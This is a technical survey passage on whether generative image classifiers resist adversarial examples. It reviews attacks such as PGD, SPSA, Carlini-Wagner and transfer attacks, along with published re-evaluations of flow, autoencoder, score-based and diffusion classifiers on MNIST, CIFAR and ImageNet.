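An attack on the cross-entropy then has no direction to follow and stays where it started. With an $L_2$ budget of 1.2, the classifier would appear to withstand every attack from this point, although a straight move of just over 1 towards the second centre changes the label. Random starts hardly help if the image has many pixels. With 784 pixels, a random start within the budget typically shifts the image only about 0.04 towards or away from the second centre, measured along the line between the centres. That changes the lead by about 9 nats out of 200.

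The logit margin avoids the problem because its gradient, $\nabla_x\log p(x,y_2)-\nabla_x\log p(x,y_1)$, is not multiplied by a probability. In the example, this gradient has a constant length of 200 nats per unit and points directly at the second centre. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses this margin, and PGD can use it too.

The cross-entropy gradient becomes inaccurate well before it vanishes. Once the correct class leads by more than about 17 nats, 32-bit arithmetic rounds its probability to exactly 1. Standard code computes the gradient for each logit as the probability minus the label, which for the correct class is now $1-1=0$. The attack therefore no longer lowers the correct class's score and only raises the wrong class's score. At a lead of about 104 nats, the gradient for the wrong class also rounds to zero. With 64-bit numbers, the two limits are about 37 and 745 nats.

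Log-densities add up over pixels, so a generative classifier can favor one class by a large enough margin to saturate the softmax. But saturation can't have been the general rule in the deep Bayes experiments, since PGD with a perturbation size of 0.3 fools GFZ on more than 90% of the digits.

### Attacks without the classifier's gradient

Li and colleagues tested for gradient masking by attacking their classifiers without differentiating through them. If masked gradients caused the apparent robustness, these attacks should do better than PGD.

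Two of the attacks used a substitute, an ordinary convolutional network trained to imitate the generative classifier. In one version, the substitute learned from the probabilities the classifier gave on the training set. In the other, the attacker could only ask the classifier for labels. Starting from 2,000 test digits, the attacker trained a substitute, used its gradients to create new images, asked for their labels and trained again. After 64,000 queries, the substitute reached about 96% accuracy on the test digits. Li and colleagues then attacked the substitutes and tried the altered images on the generative classifier.

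The third attack was SPSA, which estimates the gradient from how the logits change after small random perturbations. It ran for 100 steps with 2,000 samples per step. The table gives the percentage of MNIST digits still classified correctly at a perturbation size of 0.3. The PGD and SPSA columns use the same 1,000 digits, and the transfer columns use all 10,000.

| Classifier | PGD | SPSA | PGD transferred, substitute trained on probabilities | PGD transferred, substitute trained on labels |
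|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0 | 68.2 | 51.1 | 61.9 |
| GFY | 2.3 | 55.9 | 53.3 | 56.4 |
| GBZ | 29.7 | 79.0 | 50.6 | 66.8 |
| GBY | 7.4 | 71.0 | 48.7 | 68.5 |

Against every classifier, PGD was far more effective than any of these attacks. On CIFAR-binary at 0.05, SPSA left all four with at least 95% accuracy, compared with 67% to 84% under PGD. Li and colleagues concluded that gradient masking was unlikely to explain the robustness they found.

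The checks don't fully support this conclusion. They show that the exact gradient was more useful than these substitutes, but they can't show that PGD came close to finding the smallest adversarial change, because PGD could outperform three weak attacks and still be weak itself.

The alternatives were probably weak. Tramèr and colleagues say in their paper on adaptive attacks that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time, so they can't disprove a claim of robustness below roughly 50%. Most of the transfer results in the table are just above that level. Tramèr and colleagues also note that SPSA does badly against randomised defences.

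A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how SPSA could fail on a randomised classifier that has plenty of small adversarial changes. Suppose the random codes make the estimated margin vary by 1 nat from one evaluation to the next. SPSA compares two evaluations whose pixels differ by 0.02 and divides by that amount, so the noise in each estimated slope grows to about 71 nats per unit. Averaging over 2,000 independent comparisons reduces it to about 1.6. Suppose also that the attack has to remove a lead of 20 nats by moving all 784 pixels by 0.3. The average slope it has to detect is only $20/(784\times0.3)\approx0.085$, about a nineteenth of the remaining noise.

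The checks also matter least for GFZ, where PGD did best. PGD left it with 4.0% accuracy, so at this budget there was hardly any robustness for gradient masking to explain. The doubtful case is GBZ, which kept 29.7% accuracy, because gradient masking may explain some of that.

### Warning signs in the published results

Athalye and colleagues list several other signs of masked gradients, and warn that they may not catch every case. One sign is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Li and colleagues did not find this with their substitutes, but it does appear when they transfer attacks between the classifiers themselves. They gave GBZ the altered digits with which the momentum attack had fooled GBY at 0.3, and GBZ labelled only 20.6% of them correctly. The momentum attack had fooled GBY on 98.5% of all digits, so across the whole test set the transferred attack leaves GBZ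 with at most about 22% accuracy, compared with 32.5% under PGD with GBZ's own gradient.

An attack that never used GBZ's gradient did better than PGD, which did use it. The momentum attack on GBZ itself was stronger than both, so the gradient was still useful. PGD used it poorly, presumably because each gradient was so noisy.

Accuracy that stays well above zero under a very large budget is another sign that the attack is failing. With no limit on the change, an attacker should be able to fool any classifier on every image. Yet GBZ kept 11.6% accuracy on MNIST under PGD at 0.5, where the attacker may turn the whole digit grey, and 52.8% on CIFAR-binary at 0.2. PGD's steps were too short to use the whole budget on MNIST, though not on CIFAR-binary. The other three generative classifiers fell below 0.5% on MNIST and below 7% on CIFAR-binary, so this sign too suggests that the attack is failing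 mainly on GBZ.

A single-step attack should also never beat an iterative one. On CIFAR-binary at 0.01, the smallest budget, FGSM did slightly better than PGD on GFZ, GFY and GBY. GFY, for example, kept 96.5% accuracy under FGSM and 98.4% under 40 steps of PGD. The step size is probably the cause. Li and colleagues used 0.01 for PGD at every budget, so here a single step could move a pixel from the middle of its allowed range to the edge. The differences are small, but they show that nobody had tuned PGD for this test.

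Li and colleagues report a gap of more than 30 points between white-box and transferred attacks on CIFAR-binary. For PGD on GBZ at 0.1, however, their results are 65.6% for the direct attack and 77.3% for the better of the two transferred attacks, a gap of about 12 points.

### The re-evaluation of deep Bayes

The warning signs justified trying a stronger attack, which Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and weakened every one, although nearly all the original papers had included some form of adaptive attack. Their deep Bayes target was GBZ, which Li and colleagues had found the most robust. They attacked it on MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.3 and, in the version built on VGG16 features, on the full CIFAR-10 task with perturbations of up to 8/255. They used the original code and models and included the divergence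 detector in both cases.

More PGD steps and more random codes made little difference at first. Tramèr and colleagues then tried a very crude attack, adding random perturbations to each digit and restarting many times. After a few thousand trials, accuracy on MNIST was below 50%, even though, by the usual reasoning, random noise should not succeed where gradient-based attacks fail.

The cause was GBZ's own randomness. Given the same unaltered test digit repeatedly, GBZ mislabelled it 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, if the errors are independent, an attacker who submits an unaltered digit 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label. Drawing more codes per label would fix this but make the classifier slower. The randomness also makes GBZ's robust accuracy ambiguous, because it depends on whether one chance error counts as a successful attack.

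Tramèr and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would fool GBZ reliably. They found that three of the four terms in its score, the reconstruction error and the two terms for the probability of the code, differed little between the correct class and the others. Only the fourth, the cross-entropy of the label that a small network decodes from the code, differed much. They used PGD to attack this term alone, with 100 random codes per label instead of 10, and tested the results on the original classifier. Its accuracy fell below 5% on both datasets. The detector caught only 20% of the successful changes to digits and 10% of those to photographs, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

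They then attacked the classifier and detector together. On CIFAR-10, they altered each image until its VGG16 features resembled those of an unaltered image from another class. Everything computed from those features then came out as it would for the other image, and the attack succeeded every time. On MNIST, each altered digit fooled both about 90% of the time, depending on the random codes. When they fixed the codes, which does not affect the model's accuracy, a version of the PGD attack succeeded every time.

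### Why the first evaluation missed this

PGD had been differentiating a score that combined the important term with three others and random noise. The gradient contained useful signal, but much of the optimization went toward terms that hardly affected the label.

Something similar had happened when Li and colleagues added a penalty for being detected to the PGD loss. Their results for GBZ and its logit detector at 0.2 depended heavily on the weight of that penalty.

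| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy (%) | Successful attacks detected (%) | Digits that get past both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5 | 90.7 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 44.6 | 69.9 | 17 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 22.4 | 22 |
| 10 | 90.5 | 11.5 | 8 |

The last column follows from the two before it. At a weight of 1, more than a fifth of the digits both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector, so the trade-off between the two was less favourable to the defender than the separate rates suggest. The trade-off may also come from the loss itself. Adding two objectives together steers the optimiser towards a compromise between them, even if some other change would satisfy both. Tramèr and colleagues had similar trouble when they first tried to evade the divergence detector by minimising its statistic directly. That attack was slow and failed, and they succeeded only after changing the objective.

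### What the re-evaluation says about generative classification

GBZ is a poor representative of generative classifiers, so this result does not prove that they are no more robust than others. According to the re-evaluation, GBZ's reconstruction error hardly differs between classes, so the error mostly cancels in Bayes' rule. GBZ's label therefore came mostly from its discriminative part, the small network that takes the code as input. On CIFAR-10 the attack worked through VGG16, which is also discriminative.

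This leaves the argument for visible changes largely untested, because that argument is about classifiers whose densities decide the label. In GFZ and GFY, the image decoder takes the label as an input, and ABS does something similar by using one decoder per class. Tramèr and colleagues did not attack any of these three, and they leave it as an open exercise whether their methods would work on ABS. On MNIST, they also left out the two density-based detectors, which had caught most large changes to digits.

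Tramèr and colleagues say that they aimed to judge the original evaluations, and that some version of the techniques behind these thirteen defences may well improve robustness. One of the defences, ME-Net, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When Tramèr and colleagues removed this step and attacked only the underlying network, which had trained on such reconstructions, they still could not get its accuracy below 10% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is low, but an ordinary network would normally fall to about zero.

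The result is a much bigger problem for the practice of ranking classifiers by a fixed set of standard attacks. GBZ beat the other generative classifiers in many of Li and colleagues' tests, apparently in part because it was the hardest to attack with PGD. The 52.8% accuracy it kept on photographs at an attack budget of 0.2 is very weak evidence that it is robust.

### A generative classifier that was easy to differentiate

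An attack can also fail when nothing is wrong with the gradient. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, built a generative classifier with no random codes and no inner search. It has one network $h_k$ per class, which gives each image a single score. During training, the network learns to give high scores to natural images of its own class and low scores to images of other classes, even after PGD has altered those images to raise their scores:

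$$\min_{h_k}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\notin k}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L\left(h_k(x+\delta),0\right)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in k}\left[L\left(h_k(x),1\right)\right],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy for a yes-or-no answer. Only the images from other classes are attacked, hence "asymmetrical".

Yin and colleagues treat the score as $\log p(x,k)$ up to a constant, as in an energy-based model. They assume that the constant is the same for every class, so they predict the class with the highest score, and they reject the image if that score is below a threshold. The networks do not define explicit densities, so the link to Bayes' rule is looser than in ABS. The design also includes adversarial training, so it is hard to say how much of any robustness comes from the generative form.

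The generative classifier's results on MNIST looked strong. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues mislabelled 8% of digits at a perturbation size of 0.3, the size used in its training, and 94.1% at 0.4. The generative classifier, also trained at 0.3, was still fairly robust at 0.4. Yin and colleagues also ran a targeted attack on both classifiers and report that only the attack on the generative classifier gave the digits visible features of the target class. Because the attack raised the target class's score as far as the perturbation budget allowed, it probably made the resemblance stronger than a minimum-perturbation attack would have.

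Tramèr and colleagues expected this defence to hold. It was simple, it gave no reason to suspect masked gradients, and Yin and colleagues had designed their own attack for it. That attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes,

$$L(x')=\max_{i\ne y}h_i(x').$$

Yin and colleagues found this loss stronger than both the cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner margin. But a higher value doesn't always bring the attacker closer to an error. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the best wrong class 7. One change raises both by 5, to 15 and 12, while another lowers the correct class to 8 and raises the wrong class to 9. The loss is higher after the first change, which leaves the label the same, than after the second, which flips it. So even a perfect optimiser could fail with this loss. Such shared increases are quite natural in a generative classifier, because an image can become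 more typical under several classes at once.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced it with an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. The attack first raises that class's score relative to all the others, including the correct class, until it is the highest. It then raises the score further so that the classifier does not reject the image. The plain margin may have done badly in the original tests because it does not reward getting past the rejection threshold.

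On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a 5% false-positive rate, the new attack reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. Ordinary adversarial training does better than that. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for the network of Mądry and colleagues at about the same perturbation limit.

A robust accuracy of 37% is still far above GBZ's. Tramèr and colleagues think it is close to the true value, because doubling the number of steps to 200 and using 10 random restarts lowered the accuracy by only about one more point. They suggest that the remaining weakness arises because each network trains on altered images of other classes but never of its own, so training doesn't prepare it for attacks that lower the correct class's score. They re-evaluated only the CIFAR-10 models, so the favourable MNIST results still depend on the original loss.

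### The 2022 follow-up

Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, returned to the design with smaller networks, so that all ten together were about as large as the single discriminative network in the comparison. Yin learned a correction for each class rather than assuming, as before, that the unknown constant is the same for all of them. This raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images only from 88.12% to 88.15%. Yin also proposed training each network on altered images of its own class, which addresses the weakness that Tramèr and colleagues had suspected.

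In the main comparison, attacks could change each image by up to 0.5 in $L_2$ norm. Under attack, the generative classifier was 72.27% accurate and the adversarially trained discriminative network 70.17%, although the discriminative network was more accurate on unaltered images, at 90.83%. The generative classifier's lead grew with the size of the change.

The two classifiers did not face the same attack. Yin used PGD on the cross-entropy against the discriminative network, but holds that the cross-entropy is a suboptimal target for the generative one. For that classifier, the attack takes each wrong class $k$ in turn, finds the change $\delta_k$ that raises its score $d_k$ the most, and keeps the change with the highest resulting score:

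$$\delta_k=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}d_k(x+\delta),\qquad k^*=\arg\max_{k\ne y}d_k(x+\delta_k).$$

Trying the classes separately improves on the 2019 attack, but neither the search nor the final choice takes the correct class's score into account. The search can still favour a change that raises all the scores together. The final choice can even discard a change that flips the label and keep one that doesn't, if the second reaches a higher score. The 2.1-point lead is small compared with the 18 points the earlier classifier lost when the attack on it improved. The larger leads at larger perturbations depend on the same attack as the 2.1-point lead.

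## Does the resistance carry over from digits to natural images?

Early generative classifiers misclassified many photographs even without an attack. ABS labels 99.0% of MNIST test digits correctly, but Schott and colleagues got only 54% in a preliminary test on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' fully generative models, GFZ and GFY, stayed below 50% on CIFAR-10, where a standard discriminative network gets about 95%. Accuracy under attack can't exceed accuracy without one, so these models had little room to show resistance on the full ten-class task. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) still gives this low accuracy as a reason for designing a new generative architecture for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

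### What a label is worth in bits

Fetaya and colleagues blame the training objective, which hardly rewards a correct label. Researchers usually score density models in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image divided by the number of values in it. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 values costs about 9,200 bits. Ignoring its label adds only $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits, or

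$$\frac{3.3}{3072}\approx 0.001\text{ bits per dimension},$$

which would not show up in a score reported to two decimals. A confident mistake about the label costs more than that, and the cost has no upper limit, so a model may do better by letting the classes overlap.

Fetaya and colleagues saw this in PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, which predicts an image pixel by pixel. When they trained it on likelihood alone, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension but labelled only 25.48% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. After they added a classification loss with a weight of 1,000, accuracy rose to 85.78%, but the likelihood worsened to 3.34 bits per dimension. That is an increase of about 890 bits per image, while the class label carries only about 3.3 bits of information.

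Their main experiments used a version of Glow, a normalising flow, with one Gaussian per class in the space of its codes. Likelihood training gave 56.8% accuracy at 3.47 bits per dimension. A reweighted version divided the image part of the loss by the number of values in the image,

$$-\frac{\log p(x|y)}{D}-\log p(y|x),$$

and got 83.2% at 3.54. A split version reserved a small part of the code for the label and got 84.0% at 3.53. On MNIST these two versions had 99.0% and 99.3% accuracy.

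For the same reason, a wrong label is hard to detect from the image's density. A lead of 20 bits over every other class gives the correct class a probability above 99.999%, so pairing an image with the wrong label may reduce its log-density by only a few dozen bits out of 9,200. The log-densities of natural images differ from one another by much more than that. This is consistent with the poor performance of logit detection on the two-class photographs.

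### One flow model, two datasets

Fetaya and colleagues then attacked both versions on both datasets with the $L_2$ Carlini-Wagner attack and the Boundary Attack. They also gave each model a detector that rejects any image whose bits per dimension exceed a threshold. The MNIST threshold accepts every test digit, while the CIFAR-10 threshold accepts only 78.6% of real test images. In a second round, they designed the attacks to fool the detector as well.

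The table gives two percentages for each attack: how often it fooled the classifier, and how often it did so without being detected. The $L_2$ limit was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, about 0.13, on CIFAR-10. (The first percentage apparently respects this limit too, since the Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and would always succeed without one.)

| Attack | MNIST, reweighted | MNIST, split | CIFAR-10, reweighted | CIFAR-10, split |
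|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Boundary Attack | 82 / 43 | 80 / 36 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 72 |
| Carlini-Wagner, aimed at both | 100 / 17 | 100 / 14 | 99 / 6 | 100 / 3 |
| Boundary Attack, aimed at both | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Fetaya and colleagues conclude from the last row that their models are robust on MNIST but that this robustness "completely breaks down" on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 conclusion is secure, because each successful attack proves that the model can be fooled. For every image, the attack found a change of at most 0.13 that caused an undetected error, although the detector was strict enough to reject a fifth of real photographs. A change of that size, spread over 3,072 values, averages 0.6 of one 8-bit brightness step. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean change of 0.33, more than twice as large, to fool an ordinary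 network, and they judged the results indistinguishable from the originals. Fetaya and colleagues did not test visibility, but people are very unlikely to see such small changes.

The MNIST half of the claim is much weaker. "Robust" there describes the classifier and detector together, because the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the classifier on its own for every digit within a distance of 1.5. At the same distance, ABS kept 80% accuracy and a plain network kept 8%. So even on digits, this generative classifier was no harder to fool than an ordinary network.

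The 0% in the last row doesn't show that the detector works either. The plain Boundary Attack got past it 43% and 36% of the time, although it isn't designed to evade detection. Undetected changes within the limit therefore exist for many digits, and the modified attack found none of them. That attack had to start from a real image of another class and reach the original without passing through any image that the detector rejects. On digits, the detector usually rejects some image along the way. Fetaya and colleagues blended 1,487 pairs of digits from different classes in varying proportions, and the detector accepted every blend for only 0.5% of the pairs. It accepted every blend for all 1,179 pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs, and those blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images.

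The gradient-based attack would also have been misleading on the photographs. When Carlini-Wagner had to fool the classifier and evade the detector, it succeeded on only 6% and 3% of them, while an attack that uses no gradient succeeded on all of them. The 0% for the split model in the first row must be another failed attack or a misprint, because the version that also had to evade the detector fooled the same classifier every time.

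Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much the class determines about the image. A digit's class settles most of its pixels, whereas a photograph of a cat can have many poses and backgrounds. They tested this by pasting MNIST digits onto greyscale CIFAR-10 backgrounds. A flow trained on these images classified 98% of them correctly, but its density was worse than on CIFAR-10, at 4.58 bits per dimension, and it again assigned blends of two images as high a probability as real ones. The task was still to read a digit, so the cluttered background must have caused the change. But they ran no attacks on this dataset, so the experiment helps to explain why the detector failed but gives little evidence about whether the predicted label resists attack.

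### Why a flow's label may be easy to change

The structure of these flows suggests why their labels are so fragile. Write $z=f(x)$ for the code that the network computes from an image, and suppose that the codes of class $y$ follow a Gaussian with centre $\mu_y$ and unit variance. The density of the image is the density of its code times a factor for how much the network stretches space around it. That factor is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule, and for two equally common classes

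$$\log\frac{p(x|y_1)}{p(x|y_2)}=(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top f(x)-\frac{\|\mu_1\|^2-\|\mu_2\|^2}{2}.$$

This is a linear function of the code, like the last layer of an ordinary network. Generative training can still help by shaping $f$, but if a small change to the image changes the code a lot, the label is no more robust than a discriminative classifier's.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, found that small perturbations can greatly change the density a flow assigns to an image. They ran PGD directly on the log-likelihood, with no class decision involved, to make test images as improbable as possible. An ordinary Glow model gives unaltered CIFAR-10 images an average of 3.4 bits per dimension. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the attack raised this to 6.3. A budget of 4 raised it to 320, and a budget of 8 to about two million.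 They report that the altered images look normal to a human eye. They could also start from an image of uniform noise and, within a budget of 8, make it about as probable as a real photograph.

Their analysis of a linear flow, which amounts to fitting a Gaussian, gives a simple reason. A step of length $\varepsilon$ from the mean, in a direction where the data have standard deviation $\sigma$, lowers the log-density by $\varepsilon^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The log-density therefore falls most in the direction in which natural images vary least. A step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.005 nats where the standard deviation is 1, and by 50 nats where it is 0.01.

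A drop in density doesn't change the label if it is equal for every class. A drop of two million bits per dimension comes to six billion bits per image, whereas a lead of 20 bits is ample for a confident label. Such a lead would survive only if the drops for the two classes matched to within about one part in 300 million. Pope and colleagues did not test a classifier, so this is only a reason to expect fragile labels.

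The sensitivity of flows evidently comes partly from how people train them. When Pope and colleagues trained Glow on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, clean images averaged 3.6, close to the original 3.4, and attacked images at a budget of 8 scored 5.9 instead of two million.

### Twice the perturbation on ImageNet

In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) built a flow classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also has one unit-variance Gaussian per class, so the linear formula applies to it. Its loss has one term for modelling the images and another, weighted by $\beta$, for separating the classes. At $\beta=1$ the model had 67.30% accuracy and 4.34 bits per dimension. Without the image term, accuracy rose to 76.27%, close to the 77.40% of ResNet-50, a standard discriminative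 network, but the model's density was much worse, at 47.01 bits per dimension.

They ran the targeted Carlini-Wagner attack in $L_2$ at three levels of confidence and found that it needed a change roughly twice as large to fool the generative classifier as to fool ResNet-50. When the attack also had to evade a density-based detector, it needed an even larger change, and the detector still worked fairly well in some settings. Their plots mark where changes become visible, but they call this line subjective and only a rough guide. They conclude that the immunity to attack seen on digits does not hold on ImageNet.

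On digits, fooling ABS also took about twice as large a change as fooling a plain network, but a doubling matters less on photographs. A plain network on MNIST already needs a change close to the size that people notice, so doubling it produces a visible stroke. The change needed on photographs is much smaller and may still be invisible when doubled. The factor of two also compares upper bounds on the smallest change that fools each model, so it depends on the attack working equally well on both.

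### Better densities, no resistance

If poor densities explain these failures, better ones should help. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, tested this with a model that learns the gradient of the log-density of images at every level of added noise. The model follows a differential equation that carries an image $x_0$ to pure noise $x_T$, and computes

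$$\log p_0(x_0|y)=\log p_T(x_T)+\int_0^T\nabla\cdot\tilde f(x_t,t,y)\,dt,$$

where $\tilde f$ is the direction of movement and the integral records how much the movement stretches or compresses space. The label $y$ affects the whole path, so no large common factor cancels as it does in the flows above.

Zimmermann and colleagues' classifier labelled 95.04% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.42% for a discriminative WideResNet, and reached 3.11 bits per dimension. The flow of Fetaya and colleagues reached 84.0% accuracy and 3.53 bits per dimension, but they added noise channels to their images, so the two density scores are not exactly comparable. Zimmermann and colleagues trained on likelihood without a classification loss, and the 3.3 bits in the label were enough for their model to learn the classes. The small number of bits explains why a model can neglect the label, but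 doesn't show that a model must.

Zimmermann and colleagues attacked it with PGD on the cross-entropy and checked the gradients against numerical estimates. They used only 216 images because one forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes on a GPU. PGD fooled the model on all of them, both at 8/255 in $L_\infty$ and at 0.5 in $L_2$. If the images were chosen at random, this result puts the true robust accuracy below about 1.4% with 95% confidence, despite the small sample. They don't report whether the changes were visible, but an $L_2$ change of 0.5 averages only 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value.

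In a repeat of the blending test on 500 pairs of images, the score-based model assigned the blends lower probability than the real photographs, as it should. The defect this test exposed in the earlier flows therefore cannot explain the score-based model's vulnerability.

*Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* gives later figures for three models under AutoAttack at 8/255 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. It lists robust accuracy of 0% for the score-based classifier, 0% for HybViT and 8.2% for JEM, compared with 70.9% for an adversarially trained discriminative network. The 0% for the score-based classifier may not be an independent measurement. The paper lists that model's accuracy on unaltered images as 95.04%, which matches the figure Zimmermann and colleagues published but does not correspond to any whole number of images out of 512.

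HybViT is also weak evidence about generative classifiers. It learns $p(x)$ with a diffusion model and $p(y|x)$ with a standard classifier, but uses only $p(y|x)$ to predict the label. Its results therefore concern whether generative training makes a discriminative classifier robust, and they show no sign that it does.

JEM is closer to the definition. As *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) explains, it takes an ordinary network and reinterprets its logits $f_y(x)$ as a model of the joint density,

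$$p(x,y)=\frac{\exp f_y(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is an unknown constant. Bayes' rule then returns exactly the softmax that the network had anyway, so any extra resistance must come from training the same network to model images. The approach dates from *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019). JEM kept 26.4% accuracy at an $L_2$ size of 0.5, so it does have some resistance, though the attack fooled it on most images with small changes.

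An earlier energy-based model looked much stronger. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports a classifier that resisted 20 steps of PGD without adversarial training, and beat the network of Mądry and colleagues when the $L_\infty$ budget was above 13 on the 0-to-255 scale. But the classifier labelled only 49.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. Before choosing a label, it also ran ten sampling steps from the attacked image for each class, and the reported attack did not differentiate through these steps. An attack that included the sampling was less successful. Since an attack that accounts for the full procedure should do at least as well, its lower success more likely reflects noisy gradients than real resistance.

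### When the resistance comes from adversarial training

Dong, Liu and colleagues, in *API-Net*, report much more resistance on CIFAR-10 than the score-based classifier or JEM showed. Their method assumes that the input $x$ may be an altered version of a clean image $z$, and searches for a small correction that undoes the alteration. It does this separately for each class and compares the results:

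$$p(y|x)\approx\operatorname{softmax}_c\left[\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le 14/255}\log p(y_c|x+\Delta)\right].$$

They derive this from a lower bound on $\log p(x,y)$, which is why they call the classifier generative. But the terms for the density of the image are the same for every class, so they drop out. That leaves an adversarially trained discriminative network, which the classifier evaluates, for each class, at the most favourable point near the image. The classifier doesn't model what the images of a class look like the way ABS does.

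With changes of up to 8/255, API-Net kept 62.87% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 54.57% under 100 steps of a Carlini-Wagner attack. TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training, kept 51.97% and 48.94% on the same architecture. API-Net's lead fell from 10.9 points under PGD to 5.6 under the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack. Dong and colleagues computed the gradient as if the search for the correction had no effect on it, which may not be the best way to attack API-Net. Although the budget is meant to keep the changes nearly imperceptible, API-Net still got more than 45% of the images wrong under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

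Yin's classifier depends on adversarial training too, and with one network per class it does not scale easily to problems with many classes.

### The generative approach or poor density models?

The results for flows are good evidence that the density models are at fault. The density a flow assigns to an image can collapse after an invisible change, and on photographs, flows assign a blend of two images as high a density as a real one. Adversarial training fixes much of the first problem while keeping the classifier generative. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* also argues that an ideal diffusion model would make a robust classifier.

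The score-based model is evidence against this explanation, because its density and accuracy were both much better and PGD still fooled it on every image. It doesn't refute the explanation, because bits per dimension is an average over natural images. As in the KL counterexample, an improvement from 3.5 to 3.1 bits may not improve the ratios that decide the label around each photograph. The result does rule out the idea that ordinary progress in density modelling will bring robustness.

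Zimmermann and colleagues suggest two other reasons why digits might differ from natural images. First, ABS bases its score on Euclidean distance, which measures similarity reasonably well between digits but poorly between photographs. Second, a robust generative classifier may need a short code. ABS uses eight numbers to describe a digit, while the codes of flows and score-based models have as many dimensions as the image.

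The second suggestion fits more of the evidence. The flow of Fetaya and colleagues has a long code and was easy to fool on digits, where Euclidean distance should work well. The variational autoencoders of Li and colleagues have short codes, and they kept some accuracy on two-class photographs under attacks that defeated most of the discriminative models. A shorter code also made one of those discriminative models more robust. Most of the difference between digits and photographs could therefore come from the kind of model tested, since people mainly tested autoencoders on digits and flows or score-based models on photographs. But the autoencoder results are only upper bounds on robustness, and a better attack has already broken one of those models. Attacking ABS and a flow on the same digits with photographic backgrounds would help, because the two explanations predict different results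 there.

Recent generative classifiers are more accurate and need less compute. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) uses a visual autoregressive model, and Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, report better accuracy than diffusion classifiers at up to 25 times the efficiency. They also found that a model that processes the parts of an image in one fixed order relies more on partial cues, and that averaging over several orders gives a fuller signal. Averaging could make the label harder to change, because an attack would have to alter more of the evidence. Higher accuracy alone is no reason to expect resistance, since the score-based classifier was 95% accurate and had none. Because they need less compute, these models should at least be easier to attack thoroughly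 than one that needs 90 minutes to compute a gradient.

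## How do diffusion classifiers behave under the same attacks?

PGD fooled the score-based classifier on every photograph, although that classifier was a diffusion model with good densities. More recent diffusion classifiers compute their logits differently, and their reported robust accuracies on photographs are higher than those of any generative classifier described so far. Most of these figures come from the designers' own attacks, so their reliability depends on how strong those attacks were.

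### Labelling an image by removing noise

A diffusion model learns from images mixed with random noise. At noise level $t$ the network receives

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sigma_t\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and the ratio $\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ falls as $t$ rises, so that almost nothing of the image remains at the highest levels. The network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)$ has to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image, the noise level and a class label $y$. If the picture shows a frog, the label "frog" should make it slightly easier to separate the image from the noise, so the error should be smaller than under the label "truck".

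Up to a small constant, the ELBO for each class is minus the average squared error, with a weight $w_t$ for each noise level. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* uses it as the logit:

$$p(y|x)\approx\operatorname{softmax}_y\left[-\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left(w_t\,\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\right)\right].$$

This is exact if the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is the same for every class, because the gap then cancels. Nobody knows how closely a trained network meets this condition.

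With $K$ classes and $T$ noise levels, labeling one image takes $K\times T$ evaluations of the network. A model with 1,000 noise levels needs 10,000 evaluations for a single CIFAR-10 image. The paper measured 9.76 seconds per image on one GPU, compared with 0.01 seconds for a large ordinary network. Using a "multi-head" network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once reduced the computation. Skipping noise levels hardly affected accuracy on unaltered images but greatly reduced robust accuracy, so averaging over many noise levels seems to be important for resisting attacks.

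### Results on CIFAR-10

The paper's main model, the Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC), adds a step called likelihood maximisation before classification. It adjusts the image in five gradient steps to lower the diffusion loss computed *without* a class label, which makes the image more probable overall. Each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, because a larger change might turn the image into one of another class. Neither the plain diffusion classifier nor RDC trains on attacked images.

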